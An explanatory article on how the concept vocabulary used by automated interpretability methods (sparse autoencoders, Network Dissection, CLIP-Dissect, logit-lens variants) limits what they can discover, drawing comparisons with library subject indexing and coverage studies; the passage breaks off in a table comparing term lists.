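# How the Choice of Concept Vocabulary Limits What Automated Interpretability Can Discover

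## What it means to label a part of a neural network

Automated interpretability uses software, today mostly language models, to describe in words what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behavior from its internal computations. Researchers used to label the parts by hand, but a large model has far more parts than people could examine. Each part gets a label, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s", and people search the labels for what concerns them, such as signs that a model is deceiving its users. A method's label vocabulary is the set of words or descriptions it can output. A property with no adequate term in that vocabulary will be hard to find by searching the labels.

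### Activations, neurons and learned directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. The numbers at one point in the network, for one input, are called an activation. A neuron is a single position in such a list, so its value changes with the input. A unit is the part of the network that receives a label, and neurons were the obvious units to start with.

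Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

A small example shows how one neuron can respond to unrelated features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, where a feature is a property of the input or of the model's own state that the activations represent. Let f be 1 when the text is in French and d be 1 when it mentions a dog. If the network stores French as (1, 1) and dogs as (1, −1), the activation is (f + d, f − d). The first neuron is then high for both French text and dogs, which would puzzle anyone looking for its single meaning. We can still recover both features from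 the activation, because half the sum of the two numbers is f and half their difference is d. The features lie along directions diagonal to the neuron axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes is enough to produce polysemantic neurons.

Labeling a direction is harder when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. For example, two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature must overlap with the others, and a reading along its direction picks up some of their signal. This does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

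A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions without knowing beforehand what they stand for. It is a small network that turns an activation h into a long list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h as a sum of directions weighted by those coefficients. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of D are the directions. The first term penalizes poor rebuilding. The second penalizes large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and the researcher picks its weight λ. The whole set of directions is the feature dictionary. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early demonstration from the AI company, reports the decomposition of a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 directions, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Much of the literature calls these directions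 "features" as well. It is safer to think of them as units, because whether a given direction tracks one feature of the model is something researchers still have to find out.

### From unit to label in four steps

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, assembled a typical labeling pipeline to study its failures. They first chose the units to label, using an SAE for Gemma-2-9b, an open language model from Google. The SAE has a feature dictionary of 16,384 directions and was trained on activations of 3,584 numbers each, taken from about three quarters of the way through the model.

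The next step was to collect inputs that activate each unit. The probing dataset is the set of inputs researchers run a network on for this purpose. For each direction, Kim and colleagues drew 20 text excerpts, five from each of four bands of activation strength, so that the sample covered both weak and strong responses.

Three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) then each labeled the unit by describing what activates it. A unit that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" would naturally be described as mathematics, and one that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" as spelling mistakes. Other methods pick the best match from a ready-made list instead of writing a description.

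The last step is to score the labels. In one of the tests that Kim and colleagues used, a language model reads a label and a mix of excerpts, then has to identify which excerpts activate the unit. Random guessing would score 0.5. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) credits tests of this kind, along with open-source models, with cutting costs roughly 150-fold compared with the first such system, which used GPT-4 to predict activations. The lower cost made it practical to score labels in bulk.

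A high score means that the description predicts when the unit is active, but not that the network uses the unit. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. They also report that the top-activating examples of a random direction can support a confident description. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence of having found a real part of the model.

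### Where vocabulary enters

The available names limit which labels a feature can receive, and so do other choices in the pipeline, starting with the feature dictionary. The dictionary determines which directions there are to name, so if it has no direction for a concept, adding more names will not help. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison on the concept of refusing harmful requests: SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly had no good direction for it, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did.

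A feature dictionary can also split a concept at an arbitrary point. One of the experts who worked with Kim and colleagues found a direction that was active on words beginning with "sta" ("station", "static", "Stanford") but apparently not on "state", which had its own direction. Each description was accurate for its own direction, and the expert noticed the arbitrary boundary only when reading the two sets of excerpts side by side.

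The probing dataset also limits which labels a unit can receive. If the dataset contains no chess, a unit that tracks chess notation will look dead or be labeled for some weaker trigger that the dataset does contain. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) in which human annotators looked at examples that strongly activated certain directions in BERT, an early language model. The annotators found very different meanings for the same directions depending on which dataset the examples came from.

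A method that picks its names from a list can only use the names on that list. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) warn in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that datasets with human-labeled concepts, such as beer or hotel reviews marked up by topic, heavily restrict the vocabulary of the descriptions. They argue that such datasets also rule out detecting concepts that are not obvious to a human observer.

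People use "dictionary" to mean both a list of names and the directions in an SAE, which makes the two easy to confuse. Their sizes are independent, so an SAE with 16,384 directions can take its labels from a list of 500 words, and one with 1,000 directions can take them from a list of 20,000. Labeling a direction "refusal" requires both a direction for refusal in the SAE and a word for it in the list, and enlarging one does not add what is missing from the other.

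When a person or a language model writes the names freely instead of choosing from a list, the writer's language and habits limit which names appear. The instructions limit them too. The prompt printed in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) requires one short, lower-case sentence that completes "this neuron activates for ..." without hedging. That format leaves little room to say that a neuron responds to two unrelated things, and none to say that the labeler doesn't know what it responds to. Kim and colleagues observe that different language models have different priors and linguistic biases, and often give contradictory descriptions of the same direction.

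It is easy to find units with more than one label on Neuronpedia, a public site that displays units alongside their labels. One unit has the label "Korean and Japanese" and a longer label about Korean grammatical particles that follow nouns. Both could be right at different levels of detail. Another unit has the label "website names" and a description of common English words, and it is hard to see how both could be right.

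### Closed and open vocabularies, checking and discovery

A closed vocabulary is a complete list of concepts fixed before labeling begins. An open vocabulary has no such list. A language model that writes descriptions in its own words has an open vocabulary, and so do natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation directly into text. A list that users may extend between runs is still closed during each run. Feldhus and Kopf describe a shift in the field from fixed sets of concepts to open-vocabulary descriptions, which they attribute to the risk that a fixed set will miss novel representations the model has learned.

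Whether the vocabulary is closed is a separate question from whether the researcher is checking for a known concept or trying to discover what a unit does. To check whether a model represents the sentiment of a review, a researcher can gather positive and negative reviews, record the activations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, on them. If the probe can tell the two groups apart, the activations contain information about sentiment. Here the researcher chose the concept in advance and looked for where the network represents it. In discovery, the researcher starts with a unit whose role is unknown and looks for a description of it.

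Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can identify only concepts that people were already looking for. This limit is not a problem when the question is about a known concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider probes and other supervised methods more direct for such questions, and see SAEs as a tool for exploring which features exist.

Choosing names from a closed list falls somewhere between the two. The researcher starts from an unknown unit, as in discovery, but the answer has to be a concept that somebody thought to write down, so only the match between the unit and the concept can be surprising.

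An open vocabulary removes this barrier but doesn't guarantee a discovery, because whoever writes the label still has to think of the right description. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People might do such sums with simple carries, but the network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this only in retrospect because they had no reason to try that description, even though the mathematical terms for it had existed for two centuries.

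### Library indexing as a comparison

Librarians have a much older version of the same problem. They index documents with subject terms so that people can find them, and the terms often come from a controlled list. Suppose an article reports on hospital nurses who swap night shifts through a group chat. The indexer finds "Nurses", "Shift work" and "Mobile phones" on the list, but no heading for informal swapping, which is what the article is about, so the article is cataloged under those three. A reader who wants studies of informal swapping has no heading to look under, and a search under "Shift work" returns the article among hundreds of others.

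So far, the parallel with a closed label vocabulary is close. In both, a finite list of terms has to cover content that has no fixed limit, and content without its own term is given a broader term, a related one, or none.

Labeling part of a network differs from indexing an article because the indexer can read the article. An indexer who sees that the three headings miss the main point can ask the editors of the list for a new one, and a colleague can read the same pages and disagree. Researchers can't read an activation directly. They learn about it from the inputs that produce it and from how the output changes when they alter it. Kim and colleagues point out that SAE directions therefore have no ground-truth explanation against which to check a label. The only sign of a poor label, if there is one, is a low score, and researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the label is wrong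 or the direction was a bad one to begin with.

### A matter of logic and a matter of evidence

In its strict form, the claim that vocabulary limits discovery is true by logic, because a method can only output labels that are in its vocabulary. A closed vocabulary of 1,000 words excludes nearly everything one could say about a unit. A language model writing free text can output almost any sentence, so the practical limit is which sentences it tends to write.

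The further claim that such limits hide an important feature requires evidence that the model represents it, that no available label describes it adequately, and that knowing about it would have changed a conclusion about the model. Adequacy is a matter of degree, and a nearby term is often good enough, as "Shift work" is for many readers. Still, we have no reason to assume that all of a model's concepts have names. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, and they call the study of concepts outside human categories underexplored. Their definition does not establish how common such concepts are.

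Directions whose descriptions miss a real pattern are hard to count, as the results of Kim and colleagues illustrate. Three experts each sorted all 16,384 directions, roughly a hundred by hand and the rest with a classifier trained on those judgments. They labeled between 7,123 and 7,613 directions as noise, and between 801 and 1,430 as having a pattern that the description missed. The classifier was unreliable on individual directions, but noise was the main problem in all three sortings. These counts suggest that wording accounts for a small part of the failures, but they may understate its share, because "noise" meant that the expert could find no coherent pattern in the excerpts. A direction that tracked something the expert had no concept for would have looked the same.

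## Choosing a name from a fixed list

Every method that labels from a closed vocabulary follows the same basic rule. Let u be a unit, C the list of terms, and s(u, c) a score for how well the term c fits the unit. Then

label(u) = the term c in C with the highest s(u, c)

Methods differ in which list they use and how they compute the score.

The rule always returns a label, because any list of scores has a highest one. If the right term is missing from the list, the rule returns the highest-scoring term among the others. The output looks the same either way, because it is a single term whether the top score was 0.9 or 0.1.

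### Overlap with annotated images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first automatic system of this kind for image networks. Its list covered objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colors. The list came with a dataset, Broden, whose annotators had marked pixel by pixel where each concept appears.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, summarize the procedure. Run the network on all the Broden images, find the top 0.5% of the unit's activations, and let M be the set of pixels where they occur. Let L be the set of pixels that annotators marked with the concept c. The score is the overlap between the two sets, known as intersection over union (IoU):

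IoU(u, c) = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

A unit counts as a detector of c only if this score is above 0.04.

That threshold is stricter than it looks because the formula makes high scores hard to reach. If dogs fill 5% of all pixels, a unit whose top 0.5% falls entirely on dogs scores only 0.5/5 = 0.1. A concept that fills more than 12.5% of the pixels could never reach the threshold. A low score can therefore come from a common concept as well as from a bad match.

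The shared list let Bau and colleagues compare networks that differed in task, size and amount of training. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concluded that individual units match human concepts significantly better than expected of arbitrary axes for the same space.

Extending the list took a lot of work because people had to annotate each new concept at the pixel level. A 2020 version of Network Dissection replaced the annotators with a segmentation model, which marks the regions of an image automatically. But this version could use only the concepts that the segmentation model had learned.

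### Similarity in an image-text model

CLIP-Dissect, the method that Oikarinen and Weng proposed, does away with the annotations. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors, with similar vectors for an image and a text that describes it. The method uses CLIP to score every term on the list against every probing image, and records how strongly each image activates the unit. It then picks the term with the highest value of

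s(u, c) = log p(c | images that activate u) − λ log p(c)

The first part is high when, according to CLIP, c is a likely description of the images that activate the unit most. The second part penalizes terms that would fit many units in the same layer, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Changing the list now means editing a text file. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words by default, and also tested other lists. They labeled the units in the final layer of a network that sorts images into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, where each unit stands for a known class. They then used a language model to measure how close each label was in meaning to the class name.

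| List of terms | Average similarity to the class name |
|---|---|
| Broden concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| The ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

The units, images and scoring rule were the same in every row. With the class names on the list, the method gave 95% of the units exactly the right label. Making the list longer helped much less than choosing terms that fit the task. The test favors a list with the class names, because they are also the correct answers, but it still shows how much accuracy a good scoring rule can lose when the list lacks the right terms.

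A method can choose the wrong label even when the right one is on the list. CLIP-Dissect labeled one unit "zebra" when the unit was probably detecting stripes, and another "underwater" when a better label would have been closer to "blue". "Stripes" was on the list, since the method gave that label to units in another network. In both cases, the scoring failed to distinguish a property from the objects that usually have it.

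The list can also make up for gaps in the probing dataset. Oikarinen and Weng probed the ImageNet network with images that contained no dogs or birds, and CLIP-Dissect still named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units. Network Dissection could not have done this, because its overlap score is zero for any concept that never appears in the images.

### A worked example: the dog harness

Suppose a researcher runs a network on 1,000 images and one unit is active on 40 of them. Of these, 36 show dogs wearing harnesses and 4 show hikers with backpacks. The list of terms contains "dog", "strap" and "grass" but not "harness". The score is intersection over union, counted in images instead of pixels to keep the arithmetic simple.

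| Term | Images showing it | Of these, images that activate the unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 120 | 36 | 36/124 = 0.29 |
| strap | 150 | 32 | 32/158 = 0.20 |
| grass | 300 | 24 | 24/316 = 0.08 |
| harness (not on the list) | 44 | 36 | 36/48 = 0.75 |

The method labels the unit "dog". If the researcher adds "harness" to the list and runs the method again, "harness" scores much higher than any other term. The unit and the other terms' scores are the same as before.

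Looking at the images that activate the unit would not reveal the mistake, since 90% of them show dogs. The evidence against the label is the 84 dog images that don't activate the unit, which people rarely look at.

### Would a threshold have revealed the gap?

A threshold of 0.04 would accept "dog" for the harness unit, while a threshold of 0.5 would reject it and leave the unit unlabeled, which would at least hint that the list lacks a concept. Suppose a second unit responds, somewhat unreliably, to dogs of every kind. It is active on 40 images, 35 of which show dogs, so "dog" scores 35/125 = 0.28. The label is right for this unit, but its score is slightly lower than the harness unit's, so no threshold can accept "dog" for the second unit and reject it for the harness unit. To tell the two units apart, someone has to notice which dogs the harness unit ignores, and that requires thinking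 of harnesses.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes a unit in a scene-recognition network that appeared to respond to shops or shop windows. The concept list had no term for either, and the best match was "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", with an overlap of 0.093. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing terms, the new label included them and overlapped better with the unit's activations. The original score was more than twice Network Dissection's threshold, though the two are not strictly comparable because the paper computes overlap over a different range of activations.

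Oikarinen and Weng tried a score cutoff for CLIP-Dissect, treating units below it as uninterpretable. They chose it using ratings of whether a label matched a unit's ten most activating images, where 1 meant yes, 0.5 maybe and 0 no. Labels above the cutoff averaged 0.75 and labels below it 0.53, so the score gives some indication of label quality, but the cutoff discards many decent labels. Between 20% and 30% of units fell below it. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that those units have no simple explanation, but a unit with a simple explanation could get the same low score if the word for it is missing from the list.

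The list can also include a "no match" answer. La Rosa and Gilpin added the terms "background" and "other" for this purpose, and found that their usefulness depends on whether the segmentation model learned such a category in training. In the harness example, "other" would help only if the model labeled the harness "other" rather than "dog". Even then, the researcher would learn that the list lacked a suitable word, but not which word to add.

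Human raters don't reliably catch bad labels either. In a crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and Weng, people rated CLIP-Dissect's labels 3.57 out of 5 on average and labels drawn at random from the list 2.61.

### Apples in the library catalog

Librarians have counted confident wrong assignments like these. PubMed, a search site for biomedical literature, uses a controlled list of terms called Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). Since 2022, software has assigned the headings for all journals in MEDLINE, PubMed's main database, mostly from titles and abstracts. In *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, Wilson (2025) checked all 1,705 records that the software had placed under "Malus", the genus of apple trees, and that no human had reviewed.

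Of these, 135 records (7.9%) were not about apples or apple trees. In 80 of them, the software had processed a figure of speech, such as "bad apples", as if it were literal. Another 50 contained a name or technical term, such as Apple Inc. or the apple snail, and one mentioned Isaac Newton. All 82 records from a newer machine-learning system, in use since 2024, were correct, so the error rate applies mainly to older software.

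In these cases the right words were on the list, so the errors are more like choosing "zebra" for stripes than like the missing "harness". Wilson also cites a cancer editorial titled "Tackling Metastasis". The software indexed it under "Football" and "Athletic Performance" and gave it no cancer heading, so it turns up in searches about football and is absent from searches on cancer headings.

Software can also pick a broad heading when a precise one exists. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* reports this for 9.6% of the records it examined. Someone looking for studies of visually impaired people may now also have to search under broader headings for eye diseases. So adding "harness" to a list doesn't guarantee that a method will use it, although the method in the invented example did.

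Error rates vary a lot from term to term. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* cites a finding that 26.8% of articles indexed under "Overdiagnosis" were about something else, such as misdiagnosis or false positive tests. Closely related concepts seem harder to tell apart than unrelated ones.

### The model's own tokens as the list

A language model's tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its input and output, are a ready-made list of names. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into scores for the next token. These scores rank every token in the model's vocabulary. As before, the highest-scoring name becomes the label, but it now labels an activation on one input instead of a unit across many inputs.

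A later version, the J-lens, first multiplies the activation by a matrix that estimates how a change in that layer affects the final layer on average. In both versions, the list contains only single tokens, but many concepts take several. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to represent a black hole. The J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but "black" could also be the start of "black coffee".

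The Concept Lens method takes high-ranking tokens as possible first words and has the model complete them into phrases. It then derives a vector for each phrase and compares it with the original activation. The candidates depend on the prompt, so nobody lists the vocabulary in advance.

Gong and colleagues tested this on five models with 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts, each of which hinted at a concept of several tokens without naming it. Concept Lens ranked the target concept in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the J-lens, and for 54.5% when it started from a newer variant, the R-lens. Template Lens, which chooses from a predefined list, did so for 21.7%.

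Template Lens chose from a list of 38,400 concepts that contained only 25.7% of the targets. When Gong and colleagues added each prompt's target to the list, Template Lens ranked it in the top ten for 67.5% to 80.8% of prompts, depending on the model. Most of its earlier failures therefore came from concepts missing from the list rather than from its scoring. Concept Lens, which generates candidates freely, also did far better once its candidates included the target (80.2% to 98.8%), so free generation had reduced the problem but not removed it. The test assumes that the models represent the concepts the prompts hint at, which Gong and colleagues acknowledge is not guaranteed.

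### Combining terms and letting users supply them

Combining the terms on a fixed list produces more candidate descriptions. Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection in 2020 to search over formulas built with AND, OR and AND NOT, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". A list of 1,000 terms gives about nine billion formulas of three terms. Testing them all would take too long, so the search keeps only the best few at each length and extends those.

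In the harness example, suppose 34 images show both a dog and a strap, and 28 of them activate the unit. Then "dog AND strap" scores 28/46 = 0.61, well above "dog" and not far below "harness". This works because "strap" was on the list. If two images are labeled with exactly the same terms, every formula gives the same result for both, so no combination of terms can distinguish them.

La Rosa and Gilpin let users write the list. A segmentation model finds each term in the images, and the method then searches for the formula that best overlaps the unit's activations. They call this "open vocabulary" because users can name any concept, but the list stays fixed during each run.

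They compared it with annotators' markings ("human") and with a segmentation model that has a fixed set of categories ("closed"). The table gives average overlap for a network that recognizes scenes and one that identifies bird species. Range 1 contains each unit's weakest activations and range 5 its strongest.

| Range | Scenes: human | Scenes: closed | Scenes: user list | Birds: human | Birds: closed | Birds: user list |
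|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.388 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.170 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.077 |

For scenes, the three are nearly equal, which suggests that segmentation models can stand in for annotators. The bird network's images had no suitable annotations, so its "human" column relies on annotated images of everyday scenes. Some of the network's units then received labels such as "pool table", with an overlap of 0.328. That label has nothing to do with birds, but its overlap is high enough to pass any reasonable threshold.

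The closed method made the same kind of mistake as choosing "dog" for a harness. For the strongest activations, its labels covered 67% of the area where the units were active, but the units were active in only 3% of the labeled area. The labels were words like "bird" and "animal", which fit almost every picture in the set. When 100 participants rated the labels, they scored the closed method highest on whether its concepts appeared in the activated regions (3.83 out of 5, against 3.32 for the user-supplied list). They rated the concepts' relevance to the task much lower (2.59 against 4.30).

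The user-supplied list performed best for the strongest activations because it named species, colors and the shapes of body parts. La Rosa and Gilpin built it from the dataset's own categories and refined it over several rounds. People who don't know what a network might have learned would find such a list much harder to write.

Memory limits the length of the list too, because the segmentation model computes a score for every term at every pixel. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels and 10,000 terms, the scores take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. La Rosa and Gilpin also warn that the model has to assign some term to every pixel, so anything missing from the list is labeled with another term and distorts that term's score. If "animal" and "cat" are both on the list, they compete for the same pixels. Adding a term can change the markings even for unrelated terms, so the model has to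 be run again whenever the list is extended.

### Two million classes

In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) used a far larger list, a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. For each of 64 units in a scene classifier, they collected images that activated the unit strongly and images that activated it weakly or not at all. A logic program then searched for the class that best separated the two groups.

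The usable vocabulary was much smaller than two million, because the program's only information about an image was the names of the objects that annotators had labeled in it. The program matched those names to the hierarchy by exact spelling. It could not connect an unannotated harness to a class for harnesses, even if the hierarchy had one.

Fourteen of the units were never active, and the other 50 all received labels that scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on the original images. Dalal and colleagues then searched the web for new images of each labeled concept and confirmed the labels of only 20 units. One unit was labeled "fire_hydrant" with a score of 0.990, yet only 5.7% of the new hydrant images activated it, compared with 13.2% of the other images.

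The scoring formula may explain part of the gap. It counts the strongly activating images that belong to the class and the weakly activating images that don't, then divides by the total number of images. With 10 strongly activating images and 990 weakly activating ones, a class that fits no image would score 0.99. A longer list contains more classes rare enough to score well this way.

Even the confirmed labels are not always specific. The unit labeled "building" activated for 89% of the new building images, but also for 72% of the images of other things. Dalal and colleagues treat how often a unit activates for other images as a separate question, and attach error margins to their labels for that reason.

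### The case for a fixed list

Dalal and colleagues could refute the label "fire_hydrant" because it is specific enough for anyone to test with pictures of hydrants, whereas a loosely worded description is harder to refute. With a fixed list, the same images and scoring rule also give the same label every time, while Kim and colleagues found that different language models often give contradictory descriptions of the same direction. Researchers can also use a shared list to count how many units match each concept in different networks, as Bau and colleagues did, but a network that has learned concepts outside the list will look less interpretable than it is.

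Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, defend fixed sets of concepts for explaining predictions. Their "dictionary" is a collection of input patterns with known meanings, which makes it different from an SAE's learned directions. They write each input x as a weighted sum of patterns d₁, d₂, … plus a remainder d₀:

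x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + d₀

They then divide the model's output among the patterns and the remainder. The patterns describe the input rather than any one model's internals, so the same dictionary works for models with different architectures.

One of their tests used a network that classifies heart recordings by the width of the main spike in each heartbeat, since a wide spike can be a sign of heart disease. The dictionary held 300,000 waveforms of known shape and width. The explanations suggested that the network detects wide spikes and outputs "narrow" when it finds none. From this, the researchers predicted that noise hiding a wide spike would push the output toward "narrow", a dangerous error in medicine. When they tested this, moderate noise had that effect. They could make the prediction because the dictionary described spikes by width, the property that mattered for the classification.

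The method explains predictions rather than labeling internal units, so it is better evidence for using named, checkable concepts in general than for any particular labeling method. Schnake and colleagues also accept the main objection to fixed lists, which is that hand-picked dictionaries cannot discover new concepts. They note that a library of reference measurements cannot capture a contaminant that nobody has included.

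But their method does assign the remainder d₀ its own share of the output, so a researcher can see how much of a prediction the named patterns leave unexplained. Choosing the highest-scoring term gives no such estimate, so in the harness example the researcher gets the word "dog" without knowing how much of the unit's behavior it misses.

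## Coverage, or how much a vocabulary leaves out

Adding one word to the list corrected the label of the harness unit, but that doesn't show how many other words are missing. Coverage is the share of a model's features that a vocabulary has adequate terms for. Researchers need to know it to interpret a failed search. Finding no unit labeled "deception" is some evidence that the model has no such unit if the vocabulary covers nearly all of the model's features, but almost no evidence if it covers very few.

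### Counting concepts and counting occurrences

Let F be the set of features in a model. For each feature f, let a(f) be 1 if the vocabulary has an adequate term for it and 0 otherwise. Let p(f) be the share of all feature occurrences that f accounts for. There are then two ways to measure coverage:

concept coverage = Σ a(f) / |F|

occurrence coverage = Σ p(f) · a(f)

Concept coverage counts every feature once, while occurrence coverage counts each feature as often as it occurs. The two can differ greatly because people who compile lists tend to start with common words.

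Suppose a model has a million concepts, and the r-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/r. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern. The n most common concepts then make up H(n)/H(1,000,000) of all occurrences, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. A list of the 10,000 most common concepts would cover 9.79/14.39, or 68%, of occurrences.

| Concepts on the list | Occurrence coverage | Concept coverage |
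|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in length adds about 16 percentage points of occurrence coverage. Reaching 95% takes roughly 487,000 concepts, nearly half of the total.

The 10,000-word list lacks 990,000 of the million concepts, but a researcher who tested it on 1,000 random occurrences might find a suitable word for about 680 of them and conclude that the list is two thirds complete. A random sample is unlikely to include any particular rare concept. The concept of rank 500,000, for example, accounts for about one occurrence in seven million.

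Occurrence coverage is the better measure for describing what a model does most of the time, while concept coverage is more relevant when checking whether a model contains one particular unusual concept. Neither measure accounts for how important a concept is. Occurrence coverage also depends on the data, so a list with high coverage on news articles may have low coverage on conversations about chemistry.

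### Nobody has the full list

Both formulas require F, but nobody has a complete list of any large model's concepts, and compiling one would require a vocabulary that already covered them all. Counting the directions in an SAE doesn't solve this, because some directions track only part of a concept, and Kim and colleagues found that many others track nothing recognizable.

It isn't clear that there is one correct number of concepts. "Red", "cherry red" and "a cherry-red car" could be three concepts or combinations of fewer, and how we count them changes the denominator of the coverage fraction.

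Researchers measure coverage indirectly, by checking how well a list of words can reconstruct a model's directions, or how the output changes when they erase everything the words represent. Coverage is easier to measure in libraries, because librarians can count documents and readers' requests.

### What medical librarians measured

E. Wyndham Hulme, the librarian of the British Patent Office, introduced the principle of literary warrant in 1911, by which a term belongs in a classification when there is literature to file under it. This keeps out headings that nobody uses. It also favors occurrence coverage, since a subject gets a heading only after people have written about it.

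New subjects therefore have to wait for a heading. Biologists described the first microRNA, a short RNA molecule that regulates genes, in 1993, and the name came into use in 2001, but the Medical Subject Headings didn't add a heading for it until 2003. AIDS got its heading in 1983, two years after the first reports. Indexers had to file articles from the years between under the nearest established headings, and they don't usually relabel old articles. Researchers who use a 2017 list of concepts to study a 2026 model are in much the same position.

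The Large Scale Vocabulary Test of the 1990s measured how well existing medical vocabularies covered the terms people wanted for health records and similar uses (Humphreys, McCray and Cheh, 1997, *Evaluating the Coverage of Controlled Health Data Terminologies*). Sixty-three participants submitted 41,127 terms. They searched for each one in the Unified Medical Language System, which linked more than 30 medical vocabularies at the time, and in three planned additions. Subject experts then reviewed the matches.

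The vocabularies had a term with exactly the right meaning for 58% of the submissions, only a related term for 41%, and nothing for 1%. Their coverage was therefore 58% or 99%, depending on whether a related term counted as adequate. Many of the inexact matches differed only in detail. Of all submitted terms, 28% were narrower than the closest available concept, and most of those used the same words with something added, such as "severe knee pain" for "knee pain".

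The two measures also differed in the test, though far less than in the invented example. Among the submissions with exact matches, the best single vocabulary contained 63% of the terms but 54% of the distinct concepts they named.

In *MEDLARS: Report on the Evaluation of Its Operating Efficiency* (1969), F. W. Lancaster investigated how much harm such gaps do in MEDLARS, the computerized search service that preceded MEDLINE. He took about 300 real requests from doctors and scientists and compared the search results with articles already known to be relevant. On average, the searches found 58% of the relevant articles, and half of what they retrieved was relevant. Lancaster then traced the causes of 797 misses and 3,038 irrelevant results.

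| Cause | Relevant articles missed | Irrelevant articles retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| No sufficiently specific term | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| Other faults of the vocabulary | 0% | 18.4% |
| Indexing | 37.4% | 12.9% |
| Searching | 35.0% | 32.4% |
| Misunderstanding of the request | 25.0% | 16.6% |

A failure could have more than one cause, so the columns need not add up to 100%. Missing terms accounted for only a tenth of the missed articles, far fewer than mistakes in indexing or searching did, but for a larger share of the irrelevant results. This makes sense if indexers use a broader heading when a term is missing, because a search under that heading can still find the article but also returns many others that the reader doesn't want.

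The comparison may make automated interpretability look better than it is. Trained staff ran the MEDLARS searches and knew which broader headings to try, but someone who types "harness" into a search box for unit labels gets no results and has no particular reason to read everything labeled "dog". Lancaster's method also depended on people who could say what they were looking for, so it could not count subjects that nobody thought to request.

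### Rebuilding a model's directions from words

One substitute for coverage is to see how closely the words on a list can reproduce the directions inside a model. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, did this for CLIP. They studied attention heads, the parts of CLIP's image network that move information between regions of an image. A matrix of weights determines what each head passes on, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits that matrix into separate directions. The researchers projected each direction v into the space that CLIP's image and text vectors share, and approximated it by a weighted sum of text vectors:

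v ≈ c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c_K t_K, with no negative weights

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are CLIP's vectors for the chosen terms. The closer the sum points to the direction of v, the better the terms account for it. Gentile and colleagues ran the comparison with four lists:

| List | Terms | Level of detail | Unsafe terms | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSpan | 3,498 | low | removed | English |
| SpLiCE | 15,000 | medium | removed | English |
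| WordNet | 153,000 | high | some | English |
| ConceptNet 5.5 | 1.35 million | high | kept | many |

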